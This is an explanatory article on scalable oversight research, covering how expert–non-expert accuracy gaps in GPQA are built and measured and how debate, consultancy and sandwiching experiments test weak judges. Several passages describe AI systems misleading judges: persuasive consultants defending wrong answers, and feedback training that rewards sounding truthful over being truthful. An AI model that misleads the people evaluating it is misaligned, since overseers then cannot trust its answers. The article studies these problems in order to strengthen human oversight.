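# Expert and non-expert accuracy gaps as a measure of difficulty in scalable oversight benchmarks

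## Checking answers the judge could not find alone

Scalable oversight methods let a weaker supervisor accurately judge the work of a more capable AI system. AI developers train their systems partly on human ratings, and a rating is of little use when the rater cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. To test oversight methods, researchers need questions that the supervisor could not answer unaided. One way to find them is to choose questions that specialists usually get right and capable people from other fields usually get wrong. The difference in accuracy between the two groups serves as a measure of difficulty, though it is an open question whether it measures the right thing.

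In an invented example based on real chemistry, a biologist must approve an AI system's answer to a graduate organic chemistry question. A chemist gently heats (2E,4Z,6Z,8E)-deca-2,4,6,8-tetraene, a chain of ten carbon atoms with four double bonds. The chain closes into a ring of eight atoms, with a methyl group on each of the two atoms that joined. The question is whether the two methyl groups sit on the same face of the ring or on opposite faces. The system answers "opposite faces" and supplies a paragraph about orbital symmetry.

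The biologist has a doctorate and a search engine, but may well find a common textbook example of this kind of ring closure, take it for the general rule, and reject a correct answer. In that example, the chain has three double bonds and the two groups end up on the same face. An organic chemist knows to count the double bonds taking part because, for chains with ends arranged like these, the outcome under heat alternates with that number, so four put the groups on opposite faces.

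One rejected answer wastes an afternoon, but the larger worry concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that people rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, this method trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

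*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets out two descriptions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of using limited human oversight effectively, which treats the supervisor's time as scarce. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the difficulty as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The biologist faces the second problem, because she has time to read the answer but still cannot tell whether it is right. *Comprehension Audits* also reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

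### What an experiment needs

An experiment on oversight needs questions that the judge cannot answer alone but whose answers someone else knows. If the judge could have found the answer herself, a correct verdict would not be evidence that the help she received worked. The experimenter also needs a known answer to score her verdict, which rules out the cases that motivate the research, in which an AI system knows something that no person knows. Researchers therefore look for questions that one group of people finds hard and another group can answer, and use the first group to represent humanity.

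Researchers can create a gap between experts and non-experts artificially by hiding information. In a hidden-passage task, the AI systems or people arguing before the judge can read a text that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories so that the judge could not fall back on general knowledge and had to rely on the arguments and short quotations. Scoring is easy because anyone who reads the whole story carefully can supply the right answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that the judge in such a task is only artificially limited. They argue that experiments should ideally also reproduce the differences a very capable AI system would have from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge.

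Using real differences in expertise comes closer to testing whether a judge can check answers they could not find alone. A biologist judging a chemistry question can read the whole question but lacks the training to answer it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to resist web searches, is the best-known attempt to collect many such questions.

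Some researchers have tried to loosen the second demand. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond any single expert's ability, and estimates an AI system's accuracy from complementary labels, with which a specialist can rule out an answer without knowing the right one. The debate and consultancy experiments described below instead score each verdict against an answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct.

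### One question under four protocols

The judge is the person or weaker AI model that must decide which answer is right, such as the biologist in the example. Kenton and colleagues replaced human judges with language models weaker than the models they supervised, which cut the cost and made experiments faster to run. For questions without a hidden text, they warned the stronger model in its instructions that the judge "may know less than you".

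The simplest protocol is direct answering, in which the judge answers the question without help from the stronger system. The biologist reads the ring-closure question and chooses between "same face" and "opposite faces", so guessing would make her right half the time. Direct answering is only a baseline for oversight protocols, which help her only if they make her more accurate than she is alone.

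In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before the judge. The experimenter assigns "opposite faces" to one system and "same face" to the other. Michael and colleagues had both sides write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. The judge then commented and each debater replied, round after round, until the judge chose to stop and reported how probable each answer seemed. Kenton and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, with a default of three.

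The debater for "same face" would presumably start with the textbook rule, which is persuasive and which the biologist can look up. Its opponent would answer that the rule covers three double bonds and this chain has four. Neither the biologist nor the experimenter has to supply that objection, because the opposing system has an incentive to find it. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, based their case on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They proposed it as a training method in which the debaters would learn from the judge's verdicts, so Bowman and colleagues describe prompting existing models to play the two roles as an approximation of the full protocol.

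In consultancy, there is no opponent. One AI system, the consultant, argues to the judge for an answer that the experimenter assigns, which is wrong half the time. The biologist might question a consultant that insists on "same face" and quotes the textbook to her, but no opponent would point out the fourth double bond.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate, and they had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time for two reasons. First, they wanted a worst-case version of training on human feedback, to expose dishonest behaviour that such training might otherwise produce unnoticed. Second, they wanted both protocols to start from even odds, so that a judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50%, the same as the average for a judge who always sides with the first debater. They also doubled the consultant's length limits to keep the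 amount of argument equal.

Under the even split, the consultant must sometimes defend an answer it would not endorse, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes can make consultancy artificially weak. Kenton and colleagues likewise concede that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat. The split also differs from ordinary use, where an AI system gives the user the answer it rates best.

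Open consultancy is closer to that situation because the AI system argues for the answer it chose itself. If it picks "opposite faces" when asked directly, it defends "opposite faces" to the biologist. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2024 proposal by Fabien Roger, who included a training step that rewarded the system for convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues dropped that step, and Recchia and colleagues did the same. Dropping it makes the test less demanding, since the judge would presumably find it harder to spot wrong answers from a system trained to persuade.

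A judge's score means something different when the system chooses which answer to argue for instead of being assigned one. Suppose the system is right on 80 of 100 chemistry questions. In open consultancy, the biologist can score 80% by agreeing every time, even if she understands none of the chemistry. Her overall accuracy is then a poor measure of how well she can check answers, and her accuracy on the 20 questions the system gets wrong is a much better one.

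### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts use an AI model to try to approach expert performance, and researchers check the results using experts or their labels. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed the method in 2021, though Recchia and colleagues say a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell anticipated the idea. Cotra wanted to use existing models to practise for a time when no human can evaluate a model's work directly. She suggested finding a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then helping the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For instance, people who know little physics might try to get a model to answer physics questions as well as it would under a physicist's supervision.

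Bowman and colleagues gave the design a fuller form, with three parties. In the chemistry example they would be these:

- The non-expert is the biologist. She understands the task and wants a true answer, but she lacks knowledge that she would need to produce one or to supervise a system that does.
- The model has most or all of the knowledge required, yet nobody can rely on it to use that knowledge properly. It may have absorbed the correct rule together with a good many confused student forum posts.
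- The expert is the organic chemist, who can tell a good answer from a bad one and makes an honest effort to do so.

The work proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the biologist tries to get trustworthy answers out of the model. She might ask the same question in several forms and look for contradictions, or have two copies of the model argue against each other. The chemist inspects the result only after the biologist is satisfied with it, and compares it with what the model achieves under the chemist's own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique based on the chemist's verdict and start again. The goal is a technique that lets the biologist get trustworthy answers on the first attempt, without correction from the chemist.

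The design depends on keeping the expert out until the end. Bowman and colleagues bar the non-experts from any expert help during the inner loop, including material that experts have already written. The biologist stands for people facing an AI system that has surpassed every specialist, who will have no expert to consult. If a chemist gave her hints while she worked, a good result might depend on them, and the technique would then fail in the one situation it exists for. The chemist is still needed at the end to check her answer, because a non-expert working with a persuasive model can become entirely confident in a wrong one.

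The full procedure is expensive, so Bowman and colleagues relaxed it before testing it with people. They let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and they used the existing answers to a multiple-choice test in place of the expert. Kenton and colleagues also used fixed answers, and they replaced the non-experts with weaker language models. Each change makes the experiment cheaper but makes its results depend more on the quality of the question set. A chemist checking the biologist's answers might notice an error in a question, but with an answer key, the biologist loses a mark for disagreeing with the key even when the key is wrong.

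Researchers still use the version with a human evaluator. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who cannot fully specify a piece of software or reliably verify the outcome. The expert does not help write the resulting document and only evaluates how well it matches what the user wanted.

### The expert gap and the claim it supports

Sandwiching works only if the outer layers are far enough apart. If biologists answered chemistry questions as well as chemists do, there would be nothing for an oversight technique to make up. The expert gap puts a number on the distance:

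expert gap = expert accuracy − skilled non-expert accuracy

Both accuracies are measured on the same questions. A domain expert holds or is pursuing a doctorate in the question's field. A skilled non-expert has comparable training in a different field, and usually gets time and web access. The biologist is a skilled non-expert on the ring-closure question but would be a domain expert on a question about gene regulation.

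*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports GPQA accuracy of 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts, a gap of 31 percentage points. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. They scored nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Strict sandwiching would have been harder in one respect, since it would have denied them material written by experts in the subject.

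The claim examined here, which is easily drawn from figures like these, is that a large expert gap shows that a question is beyond the judge's competence. If the claim is true, a biologist who answers chemistry questions correctly after watching a debate must owe her success to the debate, and an experimenter can use her score to measure the protocol's value. If it is false, part of her score may reflect an ability to check chemistry that she already had and that her failure to answer unaided did not reveal. The claim also relies on groups' average scores at answering questions, whereas oversight depends on how well a particular judge evaluates someone else's answer.

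Those who accept the claim hold that when capable people with time and a search engine do little better than chance, a judge from outside the field cannot independently tell the right answer from a wrong one. Others maintain that people who cannot answer a question may still be able to judge an answer to it, because a person may be able to check an argument she could not have produced. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out to analyse that situation. A third position is that the gap that matters is between the AI system and its judge, which comparing two groups of people does not measure.

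## How the gap is built into a question set and calculated

GPQA's makers obtained their expert gap by paying scientists to attempt questions that other scientists had written. David Rein, first author of the GPQA paper, describes the procedure and its cost in a post on an NYU website. Each question went through five steps:

1. A domain expert wrote a multiple-choice question, which took roughly 30 minutes.
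2. Another expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it, in about 15 minutes.
3. The writer revised the question once.
4. A second expert validator answered the revised version, again in about 15 minutes.
5. Three skilled non-experts tried to answer it with web access, at about 20 minutes each.

The times, which Rein gives as rough averages, add up to two hours per question. He paid experts almost $100 an hour, and the whole set cost about $120,000, not counting his own salary. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, reports that the largest version of GPQA has 546 questions, so each one cost about $220. The non-experts' work took half of the two hours, so a researcher who only wanted hard questions with reliable answers could have stopped after the fourth step and saved about half of the money.

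The non-experts spent over 35 minutes per question on average, which Rein attributes to their own interest and to large bonuses for correct answers. The bonuses matter because a bored participant who clicks at random gets the same low score as one who tries hard and fails, but only the second participant's score reflects how hard the question is.

The expert validators both answer the question and test it. If a validator independently picks the writer's answer, that is evidence that the question has a single right answer. A different choice means that either the question is faulty or the validator made a mistake. The writer revised only once, so a fault that the second validator noticed stayed in the set, as with a quantum computing question in which the second validator objected to a misused term.

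### Which figures belong to which questions

GPQA comes in three nested sets. *USA* gives their sizes as 546 questions for the extended set, 448 for the main set and 198 for the Diamond set, which most developers now use to test their models.

Rein says explicitly that the experts' 65% is for the extended set, before any filtering (it rises to 74% after discounting mistakes the experts admitted). Later sources apply the figures to other sets. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports both the 65% and the non-experts' 34% for the 448-question main set. *USA* reports them for the Diamond set, as does *All evaluations*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. Rein's post has no non-expert score, but the 34% nearly always appears alongside the 65%, so it most likely comes from the extended set too. The 31-percentage-point gap would then describe the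 unfiltered questions, and quoting it for the Diamond set is a mistake.

Sources also differ on how the Diamond questions were chosen. According to *USA*, both expert validators answered correctly and the non-experts failed. According to *Sanity Checks*, both experts were right and a majority of the non-experts were wrong. Rein's own rule for the experts is looser, because it also allows questions that one expert answered correctly and the other got wrong through a clear, demonstrable mistake.

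LabIndex, a third-party listing of benchmarks, puts expert accuracy on the Diamond set at 81.3%. If both validators had answered every question correctly, the figure would be 100%. With two expert answers per question, 81.3% means that one of the two experts was wrong on about 37% of the questions, or 74 of the 198. LabIndex is a secondary source and could have the number wrong, but if it is right, only Rein's account fits it.

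### Correcting for guesses

Someone who knows nothing still scores 25% on a four-option test, so raw accuracy overstates what both groups know. The usual correction assumes that a person either knows the answer or guesses at random. If they know a share *k* of the answers, they also pick up a quarter of the rest by luck:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

Solving for *k* gives:

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

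By this measure, the experts knew 53% of the answers and the non-experts 12%. The experts knew more than four times as many answers, although their raw score was less than twice as high. With experts at 65%, the gap would have been 40 points if the non-experts had only guessed, so the actual gap of 31 points is a large part of what was possible.

In a debate experiment, the judge chooses between two answers, so an experimenter who uses GPQA has to drop two of the four options for each question. A random guess is then right 50% of the time. This raises both groups' accuracy, but it raises the non-experts' accuracy more because they guess more often.

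| | Accuracy, four options | Share known | Accuracy, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 65% | 0.53 | 77% |
| Skilled non-experts | 34% | 0.12 | 56% |
| Expert gap | 31 points | 0.41 | 21 points |

In this calculation, the format alone shrinks the gap by a third, with no change in what anyone knows. A debate that raised a non-expert judge's accuracy from 56% to 77% would have closed the gap completely.

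The assumption that people either know an answer or guess is convenient but probably wrong. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a documentation page from the UK AI Security Institute's library of ready-made tests, reproduces a physics question that asks which energy difference would let someone clearly distinguish two quantum states lasting a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. A physicist knows that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, calculates an uncertainty of a little under a millionth of an electronvolt for the shorter-lived state, and finds that only one of the four options exceeds it. A reader who has never heard of the uncertainty principle might also get the right answer by reasoning that bigger differences are easier to see and choosing the largest option.

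Experts take shortcuts too. One validator Rein quotes said that a solver could have reached the answer "by elimination", checking which options met certain conditions.

The calculation changes if non-experts can eliminate wrong options. A non-expert who never knows the answer but can always rule out one of the three wrong options scores 33% by guessing among the other three, almost exactly what GPQA's non-experts scored. If the only options are the right answer and one wrong one picked at random, she can rule out the wrong one a third of the time and guesses otherwise, so she scores 67%. Against experts at 77%, the gap is 10 points, half the size in the table. Keeping the most tempting wrong option instead of a random one would lower her score, perhaps below 50%. We can't tell from the four-option scores which of these is closest to the truth, so an experiment with two options needs its own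 measurement of how well the judges do by direct answering.

### What filtering does to the same answers

Selecting questions by how people answered them, and then quoting those same people's scores on the selected questions, exaggerates the gap.

Suppose that all questions are equally hard and that every non-expert has a 34% chance of answering each one correctly. Three non-experts try every question, and the researchers keep it only if at least two of them miss it. All three miss with probability 0.66³, or 0.29, and exactly one succeeds with probability 3 × 0.34 × 0.66², or 0.44, so the researchers keep 73% of the questions. On those, the three non-experts average about 0.6 correct answers per question between them, which is an accuracy of 20% instead of 34%. But the kept questions are no harder than the discarded ones, and three new non-experts would score 34% on them.

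Filtering also raises the experts' scores. If the researchers keep only questions that both expert validators got right, those validators score 100% on what is left, however good they are. Under Rein's looser rule they would still score 89%, because he found that experts admitted to a mistake in a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with the writer. With the stricter versions of both filters, the five original validators would show a gap of 80 points, while five new people would show a gap of 31 points on the same questions. These filters would keep about 169 of the 546 questions by luck alone, which is uncomfortably close to the 198 in the Diamond set.

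Real questions differ in difficulty, and the filter captures some of that difference. At the other extreme, all non-experts might succeed on the same 34% of the questions and fail on the same 66%. The filter would then separate the two sets perfectly, and new non-experts would do as badly on the kept questions as the original non-experts did. GPQA must lie between these extremes. Finding out where requires testing people who had no part in choosing the questions.

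OpenAI carried out that check for the experts, although its aim was to get a human score to compare with its o1 model. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its September 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI reported that it had recruited experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions and that o1 had outscored them. A *Nature* news report, which Human Progress quotes, gives the experts' score as just under 70%.

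The 69.7% expert score on the Diamond set more likely comes from OpenAI's own test than from the GPQA paper, to which it has since been credited. It equals 138 right answers out of 198, which would fit one answer per Diamond question. Inspect Evals lists 69.7% as the human expert baseline and credits it to the GPQA paper, though the same page opens with the 65% figure. OpenAI itself cited an "expert baseline of 70%" when it announced a newer science benchmark, and the accompanying paper, *FrontierScience* (2026), also credits the number to Rein and his co-authors.

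If so, most of the original experts' advantage on the Diamond set disappeared when new experts took the test. The original validators scored 65% on the extended set and 81.3% on Diamond, a rise of 16 points, while the new experts scored only about 5 points above 65%. With 198 answers, chance moves a score by about 3 points either way, so the new experts' result is hard to distinguish from 65% but well below 81.3%. The two groups may also have differed in ability or working conditions. OpenAI's announcement does not describe how long the recruits had, what they were paid, or whether they could search the web.

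The new experts' 70% is not enough to calculate a gap for the Diamond set. Subtracting 34% from it would give 36 points, but the two scores come from different question sets. The original non-experts' score on the Diamond questions is not a fair comparison either, because their answers were used to select those questions and the new experts' answers were not. A fair comparison would also need new non-experts, working under the same conditions as the new experts.

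### Letting AI models define difficulty

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, used AI models in place of a non-expert group. A contributor could submit a question only if leading models failed it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributing experts describe the set in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

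Every model tested had to give a wrong answer to a question that called for an exact written answer, but one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met this standard. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to refine them, and the organisers approved the final set. A prize fund of $500,000, more than four times the cost of GPQA, rewarded the best 550 questions.

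Filtering affected these models as it affects people. GPT-4o helped screen the questions, yet scored 2.7% on the finished set. The benchmark's paper attributes such nonzero scores partly to noise, since a model that fails a question once may get it right on another try. It also acknowledges that low scores are partly a product of the design, and warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

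Selecting questions that AI models get wrong doesn't show whether people from other fields would also get them wrong. GPQA's non-experts supply that information, which matters for an oversight experiment. One sample question is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The models got it wrong, but a patient chemist with the right anatomy paper might answer it in an afternoon, and the selection process would not reveal that.

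The rule also selects for questions that the AI system cannot answer, whereas sandwiching needs a model that has most of the relevant knowledge and a person who lacks it. GPT-4o would have made a poor consultant on Humanity's Last Exam because it could answer hardly any of the questions. Later models make better consultants (GPT-5 scored 25%), so the set may become more useful for oversight even as it becomes less useful for its original purpose. An experimenter would still have to recruit non-experts and measure their accuracy before claiming an expert gap.

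### People, time, money and search

GPQA's 31-point gap depends on who was hired, and changing either the experts or the non-experts would change it even if the questions stayed the same. Rein observes that experts in the same narrow field can know different things, and that people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and little interest in extra income. The 65% is therefore the score of the doctoral-level scientists who were available, and the world's best specialists on each question would presumably have done better. GPQA's non-experts were also scientists. A physicist answering a chemistry question can use mathematics and some half-remembered chemistry, whereas a historian with the same search engine would probably score closer to 25%.

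Participants' time and pay also affect the measured gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers who compare a model with people to report how long the participants had and what resources they could use. Its stated reason is that people, like models, underperform when too little is done to draw out their best work, and an artificially low human score can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Rushing or underpaying non-experts makes the gap look too wide, while rushing experts makes it look too narrow. GPQA's bonuses and long working times guard fairly well against making the gap look too wide.

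Search tools are harder to hold constant. *Quasar* (2017), a pair of question sets on software and trivia, avoided this problem by fixing the material that people could search. One expert per set answered from memory, while one to three non-experts used a search engine over short documents that came with the questions. Anyone could repeat that test years later with the same documents. Unlike GPQA, it compared what an expert remembers with what a non-expert can find. But a small fixed collection is a poor substitute for everything a real judge could look up, and GPQA let its non-experts search the web freely.

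The name "Google-proof" therefore describes the questions as of the date they were tested. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, an opinion piece from From the New World, argues that GPQA measures retrieval of information that existing search engines can't reach. Whether or not GPQA measures only retrieval, the non-experts' score depends on what they could find by searching at the time. In 2023, a search mostly returned a list of pages that people had written, and the non-expert had to find the relevant one, understand it and apply it to the question.

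Copying an AI system's answers would not have helped non-experts much when GPQA came out. GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, according to *FrontierScience*, about five points above the non-experts. By September 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard that has retired the test because scores had levelled off near the top, scored 95%. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the list of pages. That answer may come from a cheaper model than the leaderboard's best, but a non-expert with unrestricted access can ask a better one. If she copied its answers to the Diamond questions, she would beat OpenAI's doctoral experts by about 25 points without knowing any more chemistry than before, and the expert gap would be negative.

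Researchers building a new question set can respond by barring participants from using AI. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, told its human participants not to use AI systems and allowed them "non-AI internet resources" for up to five hours per task. Participants hired through the freelance platform Upwork had to run a time tracker that captured their screens, so that the researchers could check. *Humanity's Last Exam* instead used AI-driven search to test its questions. Its researchers looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search tools, inspected each by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

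Allowing AI answers would bring the human test closer to how people now work, but it would spoil direct answering as a baseline. A biologist who reads an AI-written answer at the top of her search results and decides whether to believe it has already received help from a stronger system. Her situation is close to open consultancy, except that she cannot ask questions. Banning AI tools keeps the two conditions only approximately separate, because a screen recording can confirm that she never opened a chatbot but not whether a chatbot wrote the page she was reading.

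## The case that the gap marks what lies beyond the judge

David Rein, Julian Michael and Samuel Bowman have worked on both ways of making a judge weaker than the system she supervises. They helped stage debates over hidden science fiction stories and helped write GPQA. Both papers came out in November 2023.

The argument for GPQA's approach is that its non-experts really do lack the knowledge its questions require. A physicist attempting one of its chemistry questions is missing several years of chemistry, which no single page could replace. When an experimenter instead hides a story from the judge, handing it over would end the judge's ignorance. Someone supervising an AI system that knows more than she does can't ask for a text that would do the same, so the physicist is a better stand-in for her than the judge who hasn't seen the story.

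The non-experts also had a fair chance, given GPQA's bonuses, free web access and long working times. The multiple-choice format strengthens the argument further. The right answer was on the screen next to three wrong ones, so the non-experts only had to recognise it, and they still scored just nine points above guessing. Anyone who says that checking an answer is easier than finding one has to explain why people who could see the answer did so badly. (One possible reply is that they saw four bare options, with no argument for any of them.)

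The experimenter also has to know when the judge is wrong, which the experts' labels make possible. Michael and colleagues would want questions for training AI debaters to be hard, with a known true answer and plausible false ones, and the complete argument for the true answer should be too long to fit into a debate. The judges should be skilled people from outside the field who know as little as possible about the topic. They expected these conditions to be difficult to meet outside reading comprehension, partly because judges learn about a topic as they go. GPQA meets most of the conditions, though a chemist can presumably justify many of its answers to another chemist in a paragraph.

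### Debates over a story the judge has not read

The hidden-passage experiments all used the *QuALITY* question set (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which was built to test whether language models could understand long documents. Contributors read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote four-option questions about it. People scored 93.5% on the questions, but those working under tight time limits could answer only half of them.

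Michael and colleagues held their debates on a hard subset of QuALITY, using questions that most people with 45 seconds to look at the text got wrong and everyone with unlimited time got right. QuALITY therefore has its own accuracy gap, and the filter resembles the one behind GPQA's Diamond set. But the more accurate group had simply read the story, which anyone can do in about half an hour.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest kind of debate. They noted that people cannot readily check an answer when a technical text demands expert knowledge, or when a text is so long that the answer is slow to find, and they studied the second case. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting excerpts. A writer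 earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

The judges were 194 online workers who could look at the whole story but had 90 seconds per question. The time limit restricted their access to the story without removing it. On some questions the judges saw only the story, on others they also saw the excerpts, and on the rest they saw the arguments as well.

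Parrish and colleagues split the results into three groups by how they had picked the wrong option. Excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, to between 72% and 74%, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

The failure may have occurred because nobody had answered the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired ten writers to rebut the arguments. They also kept only the better half of their 32 trial judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges with the story and the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time. With the arguments they were right 72.8% of the time, and after the rebuttals 72.2%. These differences were not statistically significant,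 even when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure. Parrish and colleagues left open whether debate might help with "highly technical tasks".

Michael and colleagues suspected that these judges had paid little attention to the arguments because they could learn as much by skimming the story, so they hid the story from the judge completely. The judge saw only what the debaters quoted, up to 250 characters a turn, and the software marked each quotation as genuine. Hiding the story worked, since the judge started out within five percentage points of 50% in 91% of debates.

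A debate with no limit could have undone this, because the debaters would eventually have quoted the whole story. Michael and colleagues therefore charged the judge for extra rounds:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1, and one who reached 90% after two extra rounds scored about −0.25. On average, judges saw 3.5% of the story.

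The 19 participants, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The estimated maximum was 92.5% because some questions were arguable. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least ten points about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). That is modest evidence, and consultancies began only four months into data collection, when the mix of participants had changed.

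Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated the same quotations and defended wrong answers poorly. Judges were right more often when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit. In the main human test, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

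| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The human figures come from several groups of questions. Khan and colleagues tested judges working alone on a separate batch of 24 questions, and they took the 89% figure from QuALITY's annotators. They expect people to score above 89% on their own questions, which they filtered more strictly.

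The AI judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also gives reason to worry about a single persuasive adviser. In that study, arguing for the truth gave AI models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders, and the models' advantage may shrink further as they become more persuasive.

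Khan and colleagues also calculated how much of the distance between an uninformed and an informed judge each protocol covered:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy alone)

For the AI judge in the table, debate closed 28 points of the 44.5-point gap, or 63%. Researchers using GPQA would like to make the same calculation with experts in place of readers. If non-experts scored 56% on two-option questions and experts 77%, as in the earlier estimate, a debate that raised non-experts to 70% would have closed two-thirds of the gap.

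### How much of the gain came from finding the right lines

In the AI version of Khan and colleagues' experiment, the strongest judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters. Its only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story, so the debate may have helped simply by revealing parts of it.

Khan and colleagues tested this by giving the AI judge only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with only quotations and least accurate with only arguments. The arguments made it easier for the side with the wrong answer to mislead the judge, but the researchers kept both in their main experiment because that is closer to how people would use such a system. Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that verified quotations contributed more to the judge's accuracy than arguments did. They add that a tool for verifying quotations may be unrealistic for the kind of oversight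 people will eventually need.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Extra rounds did not make Khan and colleagues' AI judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that the opening statements may have settled the questions before either side had answered the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of how well models handle long texts, reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs. When debate failed in Parrish and colleagues' study, the excerpts helped but the arguments did not.

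Retrieval is probably most of the explanation but not all of it. Human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment quoted more text per round than the two debaters together and continued for more rounds, yet their judges were less accurate than the debate judges. The amount of text retrieved matters less than who chooses it. In 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opponent would have had a strong reason to quote that evidence. Michael and colleagues also think that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent can't refute it, even if no quotation supports it.

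Verified quotations would help the biologist with the ring-closure question less. Software could confirm that a debater quoted the textbook accurately, but not that the textbook's example applies to her molecule. To see that it doesn't apply, she needs to know which features of a molecule determine the outcome, and a debater has to explain them well enough for her to follow.

Proponents conclude that oversight methods need testing on gaps in knowledge and reasoning as well as gaps in access to a text. Researchers who got positive results by hiding a story from the judge largely agree. Michael and colleagues call the gap in their study a "limited notion of expertise gap" and say it is unclear whether the result would extend to larger differences in knowledge or differences in reasoning. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak participants differed only in access to information,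 and that stronger models may have knowledge that is hard to cite. They hid the text partly because debate had not helped in their trials without a hidden text. Supporters of GPQA see this as a reason to collect questions where the judge can see all the material and still not know the answer.

### What the gap would have to predict

Rein's defence of GPQA began as a reply to people who had found a mistake in one of its questions. He agreed that other questions were probably faulty too, but objected to the assumption that any fault makes a whole benchmark useless. He cares more about validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers intend. Questions scraped from the internet or generated by a model may get nearly perfect agreement on their answers, but they risk measuring something else. Having specialists write and test each question is slow and leaves some errors in, but Rein thinks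 the validity is worth it.

His reasoning carries over fairly well to comparisons between protocols. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time with debate and 70% with consultancy, but one in ten two-option questions has the wrong answer marked as correct. If these errors are unrelated to how judges decide, the measured scores are 74% and 66%. The difference shrinks from ten points to eight, but debate still scores higher. QuALITY's filtered questions have a more reliable answer key, since every reader without time pressure agreed on the answers, but a judge's success on them may mostly reflect retrieval.

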